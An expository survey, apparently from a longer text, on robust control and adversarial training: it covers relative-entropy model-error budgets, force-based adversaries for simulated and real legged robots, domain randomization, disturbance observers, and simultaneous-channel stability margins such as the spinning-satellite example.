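Defenders of the method argue that someone would already have noticed a large error in an equation with little noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01, a shift of 0.1 is ten standard deviations, and anyone looking at the data would have corrected the model. Falconi and colleagues add that relative entropy is the natural way to compare systems when engineers estimate their models from data.

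The method also measures every error in the same unit. With structured uncertainty, an engineer has to set a separate weight for each block and judge how a 20% error in a motor compares with a 5% error in a sensor. Relative entropy uses the noise levels to make that comparison, and a single number limits the total error. The designer can interpret this number statistically, in terms of how long it would take to detect the worst-case model.

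The designer can also inspect the worst case. The statistician Irving Good proposed in 1952 that a minimax solution is reasonable only if its worst case is reasonable according to one's own beliefs. If h is a wind that no weather could produce, the budget is too large or the noise is in the wrong place. This check can reveal implausible errors that the model allows, but not plausible ones that it leaves out.

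### When silence is not evidence

All of this assumes that the noise levels in the model were measured, and often they weren't. Modelers leave noise out of an equation because it makes the mathematics easier, because the term never mattered for their purpose, or because nobody collected the data. A reader can't tell from a zero in σ alone whether it is based on years of accurate predictions or is a shortcut.

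In the two-state example, if the noise in the second equation is a fraction r of the noise in the first, the adversary can push r times as hard on the second state as on the first for the same penalty. Leaving out the second noise term for convenience therefore produces the lopsided design (9.9, 0.1). Adding a token amount of noise doesn't solve the problem, because the penalty for a given shift is inversely proportional to the square of the noise level. Raising a made-up standard deviation from 0.001 to 0.01 divides the penalty for every shift in that equation by 100.

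The economist Christopher Sims raised a related worry in 2001, that a minimax analysis may cover only a narrow range of convenient and uncontroversial errors, and that calling it robust may then draw attention away from the inconvenient ones.

The opposite mistake is also possible, because noise indicates how hard a model error would be to detect, not how likely it is. A gust-prone aircraft may have an excellent aerodynamic model, but the adversary will incur only a small penalty for distorting the equations where the gusts enter.

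Even a correct noise level can mislead about how easily a shift can be detected if nobody measures the state directly. Suppose the noise in a state's equation has a standard deviation of 0.01, but the noise in the sensor that reads the state has a standard deviation of 1. The adversary's penalty for a one-time shift of 0.1 is still 50, yet the shift moves the next reading by only a tenth of a standard deviation, and the relative entropy between the reading's distributions with and without the shift is about 0.005. Hansen and Sargent have a version for partly hidden states, in which the adversary can also distort the estimate of the hidden part, with a separate penalty for doing so.

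### Acting before the error shows

Detection also takes time, and it helps only if somebody responds. Suppose that under the design (9.9, 0.1), a steady push of 0.1 starts in the second equation, where the noise is 0.01. After one second, the evidence of the push is overwhelming and the state has moved by about 0.1. If an engineer or an adaptive controller steps in then, little harm is done. With a fixed controller, the state climbs to 1, whereas it would have stopped at 0.02 with k₂ = 5.

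Past data can't rule out an error that hasn't happened yet, either. A valve may work perfectly for ten years and then stick, and the earlier data, though accurate, describe only the working valve. The defence therefore applies better to a constant that was wrong all along and left traces in the data than to a part that breaks. Discovering an error late is also less dangerous for an economist who revises a savings plan every quarter than for an engineer whose aircraft can crash in seconds.

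An adversary with a single entropy limit for the whole run can use nearly all of it in one step. Falconi and colleagues consider this appropriate for a real attacker but unrealistic for modeling errors, because engineers usually put the same effort into modeling each step. Under a single limit, an aircraft controller would have to prepare for an absurdly strong wind at one instant. Falconi and colleagues instead give each step its own limit, which can be larger where the forecast is less reliable.

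One simulation compared a single budget for the adversary with a limit per step, using a pendulum on a cart that crosses a stretch of cobblestones. It tested three different sets of errors in the model's coefficients, with 1,000 trials for each. The standard controller's average cost exceeded one million for all three sets. The controller with a single budget averaged between 944 and 1,420, and the one with a limit per step averaged between 646 and 1,020. When the model was exactly right, the costs were 41 for the standard controller, 729 for the single budget and 384 for the limit per step.

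The coefficient errors in this test exceeded the entropy limits at some steps, but the robust controllers still worked. This is encouraging evidence that they can tolerate errors beyond those limits. The test provides little evidence about closed channels, because the assumed noise entered all four states and the adversary could act on each of them.

### Tucci's objection

The economist Marco Tucci argues that robust control protects against a very special kind of error. He rewrites Hansen and Sargent's misspecified model as one whose constant term drifts over time, with a fraction of each period's drift carrying over to the next. When he puts the worst-case shocks from the robust problem into this model, the ordinary optimal decision matches the robust one only if that fraction is zero. In a two-period example, the robust decision is 0.10839, while a carry-over of 0.1 gives 0.11245. In the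 household model, a carry-over of −0.1 changes investment from −51.1 to −57.8.

Tucci concludes that the robust decision maker treats today's worst-case shock as uncorrelated with tomorrow's. The method would then be useless against linked disasters, such as the Fukushima tsunami and the nuclear accident that followed it.

The calculation does not fully support this conclusion. Hansen and Sargent's adversary may choose any shift that depends on the past, including one that lasts for years. Tucci mentions the reply that persistent errors may belong to the set but do less damage than the worst one. Falconi and colleagues also find that the worst-case noise at different times is not independent, since its mean depends on the state, which carries the effects of earlier shocks. Tucci does show that a decision maker who expects a particular pattern of persistence should act differently from one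 who guards against everything within the budget. Such knowledge should be used by putting the pattern into the model.

### Several models instead of one

Hansen and Sargent later allowed for knowledge of this kind. Their earlier work had one baseline model and treated any specific rival like every other model near the baseline. In *Structured ambiguity and model misspecification* (Hansen and Sargent, 2022), the decision maker first lists several structured models, each with a few parameters that may vary over time. The decision maker then adds unstructured models, which only have to be statistically close to one on the list.

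In *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification*, Hansen and Sargent separate three kinds of uncertainty. Risk means unknown outcomes with known probabilities. Ambiguity means not knowing how much weight each model deserves. Misspecification means that every model under consideration may be flawed. Ambiguity and misspecification each get their own penalty, so a designer can take a large, specific error seriously without giving the adversary a large budget for everything else.

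In Sargent's formulation, a structured model is itself a shift S from the baseline, and a further departure to U carries a penalty of ½|U − S|² per unit of time. A shift of 1 has a penalty of 0.5 when measured from the baseline, but only 0.02 when measured from a model on the list with a shift of 0.8. Both S and U still enter through σ, so adding models to the list lowers the penalty for some errors in noisy equations but doesn't let the adversary alter an equation without noise.

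In *Duality and Policy Evaluation in Distributionally Robust Bayesian Diffusion Control*, Blanchet, Cheng and colleagues (2025) instead let the adversary distort the controller's prior, its initial probability distribution over the system's unknown parameters. One of their aims is to be less pessimistic than Hansen and Sargent's approach.

### Other ways to measure an error

Relative entropy keeps the adversary out of noiseless equations because it measures every shift relative to the noise. Transport distances, such as the Wasserstein distance, instead measure how far probability must move to turn one distribution into another. A shift of 0.1 then has size 0.1 whether the noise level is 0.1, 0.01 or zero, so the adversary can also act in noiseless equations. Changes in variance have a finite size too. The drawback is that the noise no longer determines how errors in different channels compare.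 The designer has to decide whether 0.1 radians is a bigger error than 0.1 meters, which takes the kind of system knowledge that Hansen and Sargent's method was supposed to make unnecessary.

Falconi and colleagues tested one Wasserstein controller on a system with three states. It did well when the model was nearly right but lost its robustness as the error grew, and changing its penalty weight gave similar results. Every model error in the test stayed within the relative-entropy limits, which favored their own controller. All three states were noisy, so the test couldn't show whether a transport distance helps where the noise is zero.

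Uncertain-volatility models, which come from option pricing, let the adversary choose the volatility at every moment between two limits. These limits replace the entropy penalty, which would be infinite. The models cover an error that Hansen and Sargent's continuous-time adversary can't cause, but they aren't a substitute for shifts in the drift. In a linear system with quadratic costs, where the noise doesn't depend on the state or the control, the adversary always picks the highest volatility. This raises expected costs, but the best decision in such problems doesn't depend on the size of the noise, so the controller doesn't change its behavior and gains no protection against a steady shift in the drift.

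A proposal from 2025 gives the adversary something other than the system to attack. Qi (2025), in *Robust Control with Gradient Uncertainty*, starts from reinforcement learning, where a neural network usually approximates V and its gradient can be unreliable. Besides choosing h, the adversary may add an error of length at most ρ to ∇V. For small ρ, this raises the cost by about

ρ |f + σσᵀ∇V/θ|

Where σ is zero, Hansen and Sargent's penalty disappears, but this term reduces to ρ|f|. Qi proves that V is then no longer quadratic, even for linear systems with quadratic costs, and the best control law becomes nonlinear. A learning algorithm based on the idea made training more stable in Qi's experiments.

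The extra term doesn't let the adversary disturb quiet equations, because the shift h still enters through σ. The new term penalizes movement of the state in any direction, including back toward rest. In the two-state example without noise, f is (−k₁x₁, −k₂x₂), so a larger k₂ increases the penalty even though it would protect the second state. Qi's proof that the new equation has a unique solution also assumes noise in every direction, which excludes systems with quiet equations.

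## The case that a few forces can stand in for other errors

The equations of a robot simulator usually contain no noise, so we can't use the places where noise enters to decide where the adversary may act. Pinto and colleagues instead chose a handful of forces for the adversary to apply. A robot that walks onto ice, or whose torso is heavier than in the simulator, moves as if something were pushing it. In their example, high friction resembles an extra force at the point of contact, opposing the motion. They hypothesize that a controller that withstands such forces will also withstand changes in friction, mass and other properties that nobody modeled.

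If this is right, a few well-placed forces would be enough, and the designer wouldn't have to list everything that could differ between the simulator and the real robot, a task Pinto and colleagues consider infeasible.

### Training the two players

The controller, which they call the protagonist, and the adversary are both neural networks with two hidden layers of 64 units. At every step, both see the robot's state and choose their actions simultaneously. The adversary's reward is the protagonist's reward with the sign reversed. Training then alternates between the two:

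1. Give both networks random starting weights.
2. Freeze the adversary, run the simulator, and update the protagonist to earn more reward. Do this a set number of times.
3. Freeze the protagonist, run the simulator again, and update the adversary to reduce that reward.
4. Return to step 2 until the policies settle.

The adversary keeps learning during training because the protagonist could otherwise learn its fixed behavior. The limit on the adversary's forces determines how pessimistic the training is. Pinto and colleagues want good performance in the worst few percent of possible conditions, and a stronger adversary corresponds to a smaller and worse share of them, but very strong forces make the learning unstable. He and Xu (2026), in *What Transfers in Robot Learning?*, treat the method as a relative of domain randomization, which trains a controller in simulators whose physical parameters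 are drawn at random. Ordinary domain randomization optimizes the average result over those simulators, while training with an adversary gives more weight to the ones where the controller performs badly.

The simplest adversary would share the protagonist's controls. Pinto and colleagues argue that the designer should instead use knowledge of the robot to target the protagonist's weak points and give the adversary powers the protagonist lacks, such as pushing on a foot or suddenly changing the friction. An adversary that could do everything would also be hard to train against, because the space of possible disturbances may be larger than the robot's action space, and simulated runs would cover it thinly. In their experiments, the adversary only applied forces.

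### The 2017 results

The experiments used five simulated robots that move in a plane. The half-cheetah and the walker have two legs, the hopper has one, and the swimmer is a chain of three links in a viscous fluid. The table lists the adversary's forces and the score of the best policy from each kind of training, measured with no disturbance.

| Robot | Adversary's forces | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
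|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum on a cart | 2 components at the pendulum's center | 1000 ± 0 | 1000 ± 0 |
| Half-cheetah | 2 components each on the torso and both feet | 5093 ± 44 | 5444 ± 97 |
| Swimmer | 3 components at the center | 358 ± 2.4 | 354 ± 1.5 |
| Hopper | 2 components on the foot | 3614 ± 2.2 | 3590 ± 7.4 |
| Walker | 2 components on each foot | 5418 ± 87 | 5854 ± 159 |

Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task from different random starts. With the adversary, the best policy scored about 7% higher on the half-cheetah and 8% higher on the walker, but no higher on the other three tasks. The average score was higher with the adversary on every task except the pendulum, where the two methods performed alike. So the adversary made learning more dependable, but these scores don't show whether it helps with model errors.

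After training, the researchers varied the mass of the pendulum and of the other robots' torsos, and the friction of the ground. They left out the swimmer, which such changes hardly affect. The policies from adversarial training kept more of their reward than the ordinary policies in both the mass and friction tests. When mass and friction changed together, the adversarially trained policies did better for most combinations on the hopper and half-cheetah. They also did better against a new adversary trained to defeat them, which is less surprising, since they had trained against similar ones.

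These results come from simulation, with a learning algorithm that the later work described here has replaced, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest. The hypothesis still matters because current methods for legged robots depend on versions of it.

### When a force can reproduce an error

Let q be the list of a robot's joint angles together with the position and tilt of its body. The simulated robot obeys

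M q̈ + h = τ + Jᵀf

M describes the robot's masses, h collects gravity and the effects of speed, τ is the effort of the motors and f is the adversary's force. The matrix Jᵀ converts a force at one point of the body into its effect on each entry of q. Now suppose the real robot has M + ΔM and h + Δh, with no adversary. Moving the extra terms to the right gives

M q̈ + h = τ − (ΔM q̈ + Δh)

The real robot therefore moves as the simulated one would under an extra force of −(ΔM q̈ + Δh). *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (Cha, Cha and colleagues, 2025) makes the same rearrangement with errors in the motors and in ground contact included. So far the hypothesis is just algebra, and it holds for any mechanical error.

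But the adversary can produce that push only if, at each instant, some force f within the budget satisfies Jᵀf = −(ΔM q̈ + Δh). In terms of the state equation, the true dynamics minus the nominal dynamics must lie in the range of E. The count below leaves out the equations that only define velocity.

A planar robot with n joints has n + 3 degrees of freedom, because its body can also move horizontally and vertically, and rotate. The pendulum on its cart has two. The last two columns of the table follow from where the forces act.

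| Robot | Directions the adversary can push, at most | Can it reproduce a mass error? | Can it reproduce a friction error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum on a cart | 2 of 2 | Yes, away from upright | Not tested |
| Half-cheetah | 6 of 9 | In part | Roughly |
| Swimmer | 3 of 5 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Hopper | 2 of 6 | Not in general | Roughly |
| Walker | 4 of 9 | Not in general | Roughly |

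The adversary's action on the swimmer has three components only if one is a turning moment, since a force at a single point in a plane has just two. The adversary can only roughly reproduce friction errors because friction acts at the sole, while the adversary pushes on the foot as a whole.

These counts are upper limits, as the pendulum example shows. Let θ be the pendulum's tilt and l the distance from the pivot to its center, and let the adversary push with a horizontal force f₁ and a vertical force f₂. The force f₁ acts on the cart, and the torque on the pendulum is l(f₁ cos θ − f₂ sin θ). When the pendulum is exactly upright, sin θ is zero, so f₂ has no effect. The adversary then has only one direction instead of two, because f₁ pushes the cart and the pendulum in a fixed ratio.

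Near upright, the adversary needs a large force to recover the lost direction. To turn the pendulum without pushing the cart, it has to use the vertical force alone. If l is 0.5 m, a torque of 0.1 newton-meters requires 1.2 newtons at a tilt of 10 degrees and 11.5 newtons at 1 degree. An adversary limited to 5 newtons can produce that torque at 10 degrees but not at 1 degree. A good controller keeps the pendulum near upright, where this adversary is weakest.

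### A hopper with a heavier torso

The simulated hopper's torso had a mass of 3.53 kg. Suppose the real torso has an extra kilogram concentrated at its center. Applying a force of −1 kg × (a + g) to the simulated torso reproduces the effect of that kilogram, where a is the torso's upward acceleration and g is 9.8 m/s². The force is 9.8 newtons downward while the hopper stands still, 19.8 newtons downward if the torso accelerates upward at 10 m/s² during a jump, and zero if the torso falls freely.

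To imitate the extra kilogram, an adversary would have to match its force to the acceleration at every moment. That acceleration depends on the motor torques the protagonist chooses at the same time, so the adversary can only predict it. The earlier pendulum example avoided this problem by solving for the acceleration first, which turned the mass error into a fixed fraction of the control torque.

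For the hopper, a bigger obstacle is where the force acts. Extra weight in the torso presses down through the bent knee, and the knee motor has to carry it. But the adversary can push only on the foot. As long as the foot stays planted, the ground cancels that push, and the load on the knee doesn't change. A larger budget doesn't help unless it is large enough to move the foot.

The adversary that Pinto and colleagues trained for the hopper could make its foot slip. It pushed the foot horizontally in the air and pulled it against gravity on the ground, which reduced friction. The hopper's friction test therefore introduced an error that the adversary could roughly reproduce, while its mass test introduced one that it mostly couldn't. The same is true of the walker. The half-cheetah's adversary can push on the torso to reproduce the extra weight of a heavier one, but it can't in general reproduce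 the extra resistance to rotation.

### Getting better without having seen the error

Yet the hopper and walker trained against adversaries also did better in the mass tests. If their adversaries couldn't reproduce the effect of a heavier torso, the improvement must have come from something else.

One likely explanation is that pushes take the robot into awkward positions it would otherwise never reach. A controller trained to recover from a stumble can use the same recovery whatever caused the stumble, as long as the resulting state is close to one it encountered in training.

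A controller may also respond to pushes by becoming more forceful in general, which can help with some errors and hurt with others. For the pendulum controller u = −19.6 θ − 5 ω, doubling both coefficients cuts the worst-case gain from 0.102 to 0.034 and raises the limit on the weight from 2 kg to 4 kg. But with the 1 kg weight, it also reduces the tolerable delay between measurement and torque from 0.19 seconds to 0.12 seconds.

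The delay lies within the range of E, because a torque that arrives d seconds late is equivalent to an extra torque of u(t − d) − u(t) in the motor's own channel. But this extra torque grows with the controller's coefficients, while a gust of wind does not. An error within the range of E can therefore behave quite differently from the disturbances that a fixed budget allows.

The 2017 tests show that adversarial training improved tolerance to two kinds of error on several simulated robots. They can't show that the forces were standing in for those errors, because they compared adversarial training only with ordinary training. Applying random forces at the same points would have shown how much of the gain came from variety alone, and moving the points would have shown how much their position mattered. A population of adversaries might also have found attacks that a single one missed.

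A robot can tolerate mass errors even if it trained without disturbances. In *Dynamics Randomization Revisited*, Xie, Da and colleagues (2020) trained a four-legged robot, the Laikago, in a simulator with fixed physical parameters. The real robot then trotted with 10 kg of bricks on its back and tolerated a delay of 16 milliseconds, although its actual delay was usually below 4 milliseconds. They attribute this to soft joint control and a good estimate of the body's velocity. Randomizing the parameters was not enough to compensate for stiff joints or a missing velocity estimate. They conclude that domain randomization is "neither necessary nor sufficient" in some settings. The hardware test covered only one policy for each gait, but it suggests that when a robot trained against an adversary carries extra mass, the adversary may not be the reason.

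### Random forces and random parameters

Random force injection replaces the adversary's forces with random ones. *Crossing the Gap* (Valassakis, Ding and Johns, 2020) adds a random force to every degree of freedom at every simulation step. The simulator can therefore push in any direction, so the range condition is satisfied. The paper compares this method with domain randomization on a real seven-joint arm that had to reach a point, push a puck, or tilt a plate so that an object slid to a target. The table gives real-world success rates for policies without memory, from 21 trials per entry for reaching and pushing and 7 for sliding.

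| Training | Reaching | Pushing | Sliding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed simulator | 19% | 19% | 0% |
| Random parameters | 62% | 33% | 0% |
| Random forces | 86% | 81% | 14% |

Random forces also took much less work to tune. They had between 7 and 13 settings, which took a few hours, whereas domain randomization had between 31 and 67 and took several days. Valassakis and colleagues conclude only that random forces did no worse than the alternatives. On the sliding task, the random-force policy succeeded in one of seven trials and dropped the object in four, while the random-parameter policy never dropped the object but never reached the target.

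These forces average zero and change at every step, so they resemble a mass error even less than an adversary's push does. A steady force of 1 newton brings a 1 kg cart to 1 m/s after a second. Random forces with a standard deviation of 1 newton, redrawn a hundred times a second, typically leave it moving at about 0.1 m/s. Valassakis and colleagues accordingly explain the method's success by the variety of states the robot visits. A later extension adds a random motor-torque offset that stays fixed for a whole episode, which makes the disturbance more like a lasting error.

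Domain randomization varies the causes of error themselves. *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (Peng et al., 2017) randomized 95 parameters for an arm that pushes a puck, including masses, friction, the time between actions and sensor noise. A policy without memory failed in all 10 trials on the real arm when trained without randomization. With randomization, a policy without memory succeeded in 67% of trials, and one with memory in 89%.

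They then held some parameters fixed during training, to see which ones mattered for the policy with memory:

| Training | Success on the real arm |
|---|---|
| All parameters random | 89% |
| Fixed mass of the arm's links | 64% |
| Fixed puck friction | 48% |
| Fixed time between actions | 29% |
| No sensor noise | 25% |

The two largest losses came from timing and sensing. Both kinds of error reach the robot through its own motors, as late or mistaken commands, and an adversary that pushes on a foot or a torso never produces them. This is the strongest evidence here that a few body forces can't stand in for every kind of error. But it comes from one task with 12 to 28 trials per row, and Valassakis and colleagues got worse results when they added sensor noise and delays to their random forces. Success fell from 86% to 71% on reaching and from 81% to 38% on pushing. They suspect that the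 extra settings needed more tuning.

Domain randomization is also limited, because it can only produce errors that the simulator's formulas allow. If the real motors have a kind of friction that the simulator doesn't model, no choice of parameters will reproduce it. Cha and colleagues explicitly state the condition that the mismatch between simulator and robot, written as a torque, must be one that some setting of the parameters could generate.

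### Torques that depend on the robot's movement

Cha and colleagues replaced the random parameters with random functions. At the start of each simulated episode, they give a small neural network random weights. The network takes in the robot's state and outputs an extra torque of up to 50 newton-meters for every leg joint and a force of up to 80 newtons on the body. Unlike a random force that changes at every step, this disturbance depends on how the robot moves, as the effects of friction or a weak motor do. The network is not an adversary, because it is not trained to do harm. Half of the simulated robots have no disturbance, so that the policy also learns a proper gait.

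They tested the method on TOCABI, a humanoid robot 180 cm tall with a mass of about 100 kg. In one simulated test, they added joint springs that were absent from training and commanded a speed of 0.8 m/s. The policy trained with state-dependent torques walked at 0.36 m/s, the one trained with random force injection walked at 0.06 m/s, and the one trained with domain randomization made no progress. The domain randomization policy had reached only 0.42 m/s without the springs, so part of its failure may reflect a weak baseline.

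In another test, 2,048 simulated robots had parameters drawn from ranges 10% wider than those used for domain randomization. Of the robots trained on state-dependent torques, 98.4% stayed up, compared with 89.5% for domain randomization and 77.9% for random force injection. Domain randomization thus did better than random force injection when the errors were in the parameters it randomized, but worse on springs, which it couldn't represent.

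On the real robot, all three methods worked about equally well on a laboratory floor. On a soft gym mat 6 cm thick, every policy trained with domain randomization fell, while some of the policies trained with random forces and all of those trained with state-dependent torques got across.

This supports the idea that torques can stand in for very different errors, including soft ground that the simulator never contained. But the disturbance involves more than a few forces, since it acts on all 12 controlled leg joints and on the body in three directions, or 15 of the robot's 18 degrees of freedom. It leaves out the three turning moments on the body, which Cha and colleagues assume are negligible, although an off-center load produces such a moment.

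Delay still needed separate treatment, so all three methods in the comparison also trained with random delays of up to 10 milliseconds. *HiLo* (2025), which trains a humanoid with random forces on 23 joints, also adds an action delay because the forces don't account for the robot's slow response.

### Estimating the force while the robot walks

The newest work uses the equivalence between errors and forces after training as well. If a robot knows its motor torques and its movements, it can compute the extra torque that would explain why it isn't moving as its model predicts. Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, lump extra load, shifts in the center of mass, weak motors and pushes into one such torque for each of the 12 joints of a four-legged robot. The program that estimates it, called a disturbance observer, corrects its estimate in proportion to the remaining error:

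rate of change of the estimate = L × (true torque − estimate)

The robot subtracts the estimate from its motor commands and also passes it to the learned policy. With L = 1 per second, the estimate's error eventually stays within 2 newton-meters if the disturbance changes by at most 2 newton-meters per second, and approaches zero if the load is constant. Forces at the feet change much too fast for this method to track, so a separate calculation estimates them from the joints and the motion sensor.

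The 11.6 kg robot trained in simulation with at most 3 kg of extra load, but in reality it walked with 11.5 kg. A comparison policy without the observer carried 7.5 kg, and a version that only subtracted the estimated disturbance carried 11 kg. Most of the gain therefore came from canceling the disturbance, which did not require the policy to have trained against it.

The observer matters less for a sudden push because it is slow, covering only 38% of a constant disturbance in 0.48 seconds. In simulation, the robot recovered 72 milliseconds after the end of an 80-newton sideways push that lasted 0.48 seconds, while the comparison policy took 204 milliseconds. Han and colleagues credit this result to the policy and the observer together.

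A legged robot can't cancel everything in this way, because no motor acts directly on its trunk. A push on the trunk is an unmatched disturbance, and the robot has to respond through its legs. *ADAPT* (Lyu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) estimates the disturbance on a humanoid in all 35 directions, 29 for the joints and six for the trunk. It gives the estimate to the policy rather than subtracting it, and the policy learns how to respond.

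In training, the pulls on the torso reached 40 newtons. In simulated tests at 60 newtons, the robot with the observer followed its commanded speed better and drifted less than one without it. In tests on the real robot with a 4 kg weight in one hand, also outside the training range, the robot leaned away from the load with the observer and sagged toward it without. The estimates of outside force were less accurate on the real robot than in simulation because they also included joint friction and errors in the motor model. The observer also lags behind sudden pushes and footfalls, and Lyu and colleagues note that lumping these together with slower disturbances can make the policy somewhat too cautious.

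## The case for letting the adversary act through several channels at once

Forces on a robot's body can't reproduce late commands or faulty sensor readings, so a designer who worries about those has to let the adversary act through more channels. Testing one channel at a time, with the others held at their normal values, can miss small disturbances that are dangerous only in combination.

US military specifications for flight control once required engineers to vary the gain and phase of one feedback path at a time, leaving every other path unchanged. Lehtomaki, Sandell and Athans (1980) quote this rule in *Robustness Results in LQG Based Multivariable Control Designs* and object that real errors don't stay in one loop. When an aircraft changes speed or altitude, all its control surfaces become more or less effective, so the gains of all the loops change together.

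### Two motors on a spinning satellite

The standard example of the problem first appeared in Doyle's *Robustness of multiloop linear feedback systems* (1979), and MathWorks' *MIMO Stability Margins for Spinning Satellite* works through it. A cylindrical satellite spins at a constant rate around its axis of symmetry. Two torques, u₁ and u₂, control how fast it turns about the two axes perpendicular to that one. If x₁ and x₂ are those two rates, then

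dx₁/dt = 10x₂ + u₁

dx₂/dt = −10x₁ + u₂

The terms with 10 come from the spin, which turns motion about one axis into motion about the other. Sensors measure the combinations x₁ + 10x₂ and x₂ − 10x₁, and the controller sends each one, with its sign reversed, to the matching motor:

u₁ = −(x₁ + 10x₂)

u₂ = −(x₂ − 10x₁)

This cancels the terms with 10 and leaves dx₁/dt = −x₁ and dx₂/dt = −x₂, so each rate returns to zero without affecting the other.

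Now suppose the motors multiply their commands by f₁ and f₂. The cancellation is no longer exact:

dx₁/dt = −f₁x₁ + 10(1 − f₁)x₂

dx₂/dt = −f₂x₂ − 10(1 − f₂)x₁

The characteristic polynomial is s² + (f₁ + f₂)s + f₁f₂ + 100(1 − f₁)(1 − f₂). The satellite is stable exactly when the coefficient of s and the constant term are both positive.

If one gain is exactly 1, the term with 100 vanishes, and the satellite is stable for any positive value of the other gain. Testing one motor at a time therefore reveals no instability, even if the test raises that motor's gain a thousandfold. But with f₁ = 0.9 and f₂ = 1.1, the second expression is 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, so the satellite is unstable.

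Putting these two gains into the equations shows why:

dx₁/dt = −0.9x₁ + x₂

dx₂/dt = x₁ − 1.1x₂

Each rate now makes the other grow slightly faster than the damping can reduce it. If one motor were accurate, its cancellation would still be exact and only one rate would affect the other, so this mutual growth couldn't occur.

Errors of 10% cause a slow instability, in which a deviation takes about 139 seconds to double. With errors of 20% in opposite directions, it doubles in about 0.7 seconds. The system stays stable if both motors' gains rise or fall by the same factor, however large, so the adversary can expose the fault only if it can change the two gains independently.

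The weakness comes from the controller, and MathWorks' *Robust Controller for Spinning Satellite* designs one that overcomes it. A simpler controller calculates the two rates from the measurements and uses u₁ = −x₁ and u₂ = −x₂. The second stability condition then becomes f₁f₂ + 100 > 0, which holds for all positive gains. However, a push about one axis also makes the satellite turn about the other. A designer who had tested only one motor at a time would see no reason to accept this drawback.

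### Margins for simultaneous errors

A multi-loop margin is the range within which all the gains can vary independently without making the system unstable. For the satellite, we can find it by hand. The worst case puts one gain at the top of the range, γ, and the other at the bottom, 1/γ. The second stability condition becomes

1 − 100(γ − 1)²/γ > 0

which holds up to γ = 1.105. Both gains can therefore vary freely between about 0.905 and 1.105. Seiler, Packard and Gahinet's *An Introduction to Disk Margins* (2020) gives the same range, from a calculation that also covers shifts in phase. That calculation is a case of the structured singular value, with one block for each motor.

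If the sensors' gains can be wrong too, the range shrinks to about 0.951 to 1.051. Each sensor feeds one motor, so a 5% error in the sensor and a 5% error in the motor multiply to roughly 10%, which is the error that already caused trouble. A margin can therefore shrink without revealing a new weakness, because the adversary has more places to introduce the same error.

Phase margins help separate this effect from a real interaction. A phase margin is the shift in timing, in degrees of a cycle, that a loop tolerates before it becomes unstable. Two delays in the same loop add up, so if they are equal, each can use half the margin. If simultaneous errors in two channels leave each channel with much less than half of the smaller separate margin, the errors are interacting as well as adding up. The table compares the satellite with two nested loops from NASA's *Robust Control Design and Analysis*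 (2025), in which a fast inner loop carries out the commands of a slower outer one.

| System | Smaller margin, one channel at a time | Half of that margin | Margin with both channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nested loops with bandwidths of 30 and 5 rad/s | 63° | 31.5° | 46° |
| Nested loops with bandwidths of 30 and 15 rad/s | 34° | 17° | 21° |
| Satellite | 90° | 45° | 5.7° |

Letting the adversary act through both channels reduces the margin in all three cases. For the nested loops, more than half the margin remains, so adding the channels' separate effects is enough to explain the loss. The satellite's margin is about an eighth of what adding those effects would leave.

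NASA's rule of thumb is that a system should tolerate gains from 0.5 to 2, or phase shifts of 37 degrees, at all its inputs at once. Large systems often can't meet this, because margins tend to shrink as the number of channels grows. Engineers then have to use their knowledge of the particular system to set the requirement, much as they would when choosing which channels the adversary may act through.

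### From motor gains to walking robots

*Adversarial joint attacks on legged robots* (Otomo, Kera and Kawamoto, 2022) tests the same kind of error as the satellite's on two simulated walking robots. The adversary multiplies each joint's torque by its own constant factor, and a search over thousands of simulated walks looks for the most harmful set of factors. On Ant, a four-legged robot with eight joints, changes of up to 30% clearly reduced the reward. With a 50% limit, the most harmful set changed the torques in three legs but barely changed those in the fourth, which unbalanced the gait. The two-legged Humanoid, with 17 joints, was unaffected even at 50%. Otomo and colleagues did not report attacks on single joints, so we can't tell whether Ant's falls required a combination.

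Two years later, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran a more realistic test in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, attacking ANYmal, a four-legged robot weighing roughly 50 kg. Their main target was a neural-network controller that had helped to win the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a US competition for robots working underground. With this controller, the robot had rarely fallen in the field.

A second network, the adversary, was trained to make the robot fall. It received the same information as the controller, and its reward increased when the robot tilted, shook or overloaded its motors. It could act through three channels, by changing the operator's commands, falsifying the robot's estimate of its own orientation, and pushing on the robot's feet.

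| Channels open | Limits | Did the robot fall? |
|---|---|---|
| Commands | 0.5 m/s in each horizontal direction, 0.5 rad/s for turning | No |
| Orientation readings | 3° of error about each axis | No |
| Forces on the feet | 15 newtons along each axis | No |
| Any two of these, or all three | The same | Yes |

The limits on the adversary's signals reflect experience with real robots. For example, motion-capture measurements found orientation errors of almost 3 degrees as the robot crossed a flat indoor floor. The adversary could change each signal by at most a tenth of its limit every 0.02 seconds, and an additional penalty during training kept it from jumping between extremes. Shi and colleagues left out errors in the joint sensors because these are negligible on modern robots. Even when an adversary has several channels, engineers may therefore choose them based on their knowledge of the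 machine.

The real robot also lost its balance when the adversary attacked both the commands and the orientation readings. It stayed upright when the researchers scaled the orientation errors down to 2 degrees. Both results matched the simulation. The researchers couldn't reproduce the foot forces accurately in the laboratory, so every result involving them comes from simulation.

In simulation, attacks on commands and orientation readings also toppled a smaller robot, the Unitree A1, whose controller plans its steps from an explicit model instead of using a neural network. On stairs, an adversary that received terrain data turned ANYmal toward an edge before toppling it, but it didn't turn the robot first on flat ground.

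### Hardened on one side

In another experiment, Shi and colleagues had the simulated robot walk forward at 0.4 m/s using a simpler controller that had no information about the terrain. The adversary could push the body only forward, backward or to one side, with up to 100 newtons along each axis, and it made the robot fall. The researchers retrained the controller against these attacks, then trained a new adversary that could push to either side. The robot fell again, mostly because of pushes toward the side where the first adversary couldn't push.

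In a variation, the controller first trained with random pushes within 45 degrees of forward or backward. The first adversary toppled it to the left. Retraining made it resist leftward pushes, but a second adversary found that it was still weak against rightward ones. Another round of retraining improved its resistance on both sides.

This is the understatement problem from the two-state example, since success against the first adversary made the controller look safer than it was. It isn't clear that there was also a bias, because the results show that the other side stayed weak, but not that retraining made it weaker.

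In *Robust RL Control for Bipedal Locomotion with Closed Kinematic Chains* (2025), training against an adversary gave a two-legged robot more even resistance to pushes from different directions.

### Random tests and human attackers

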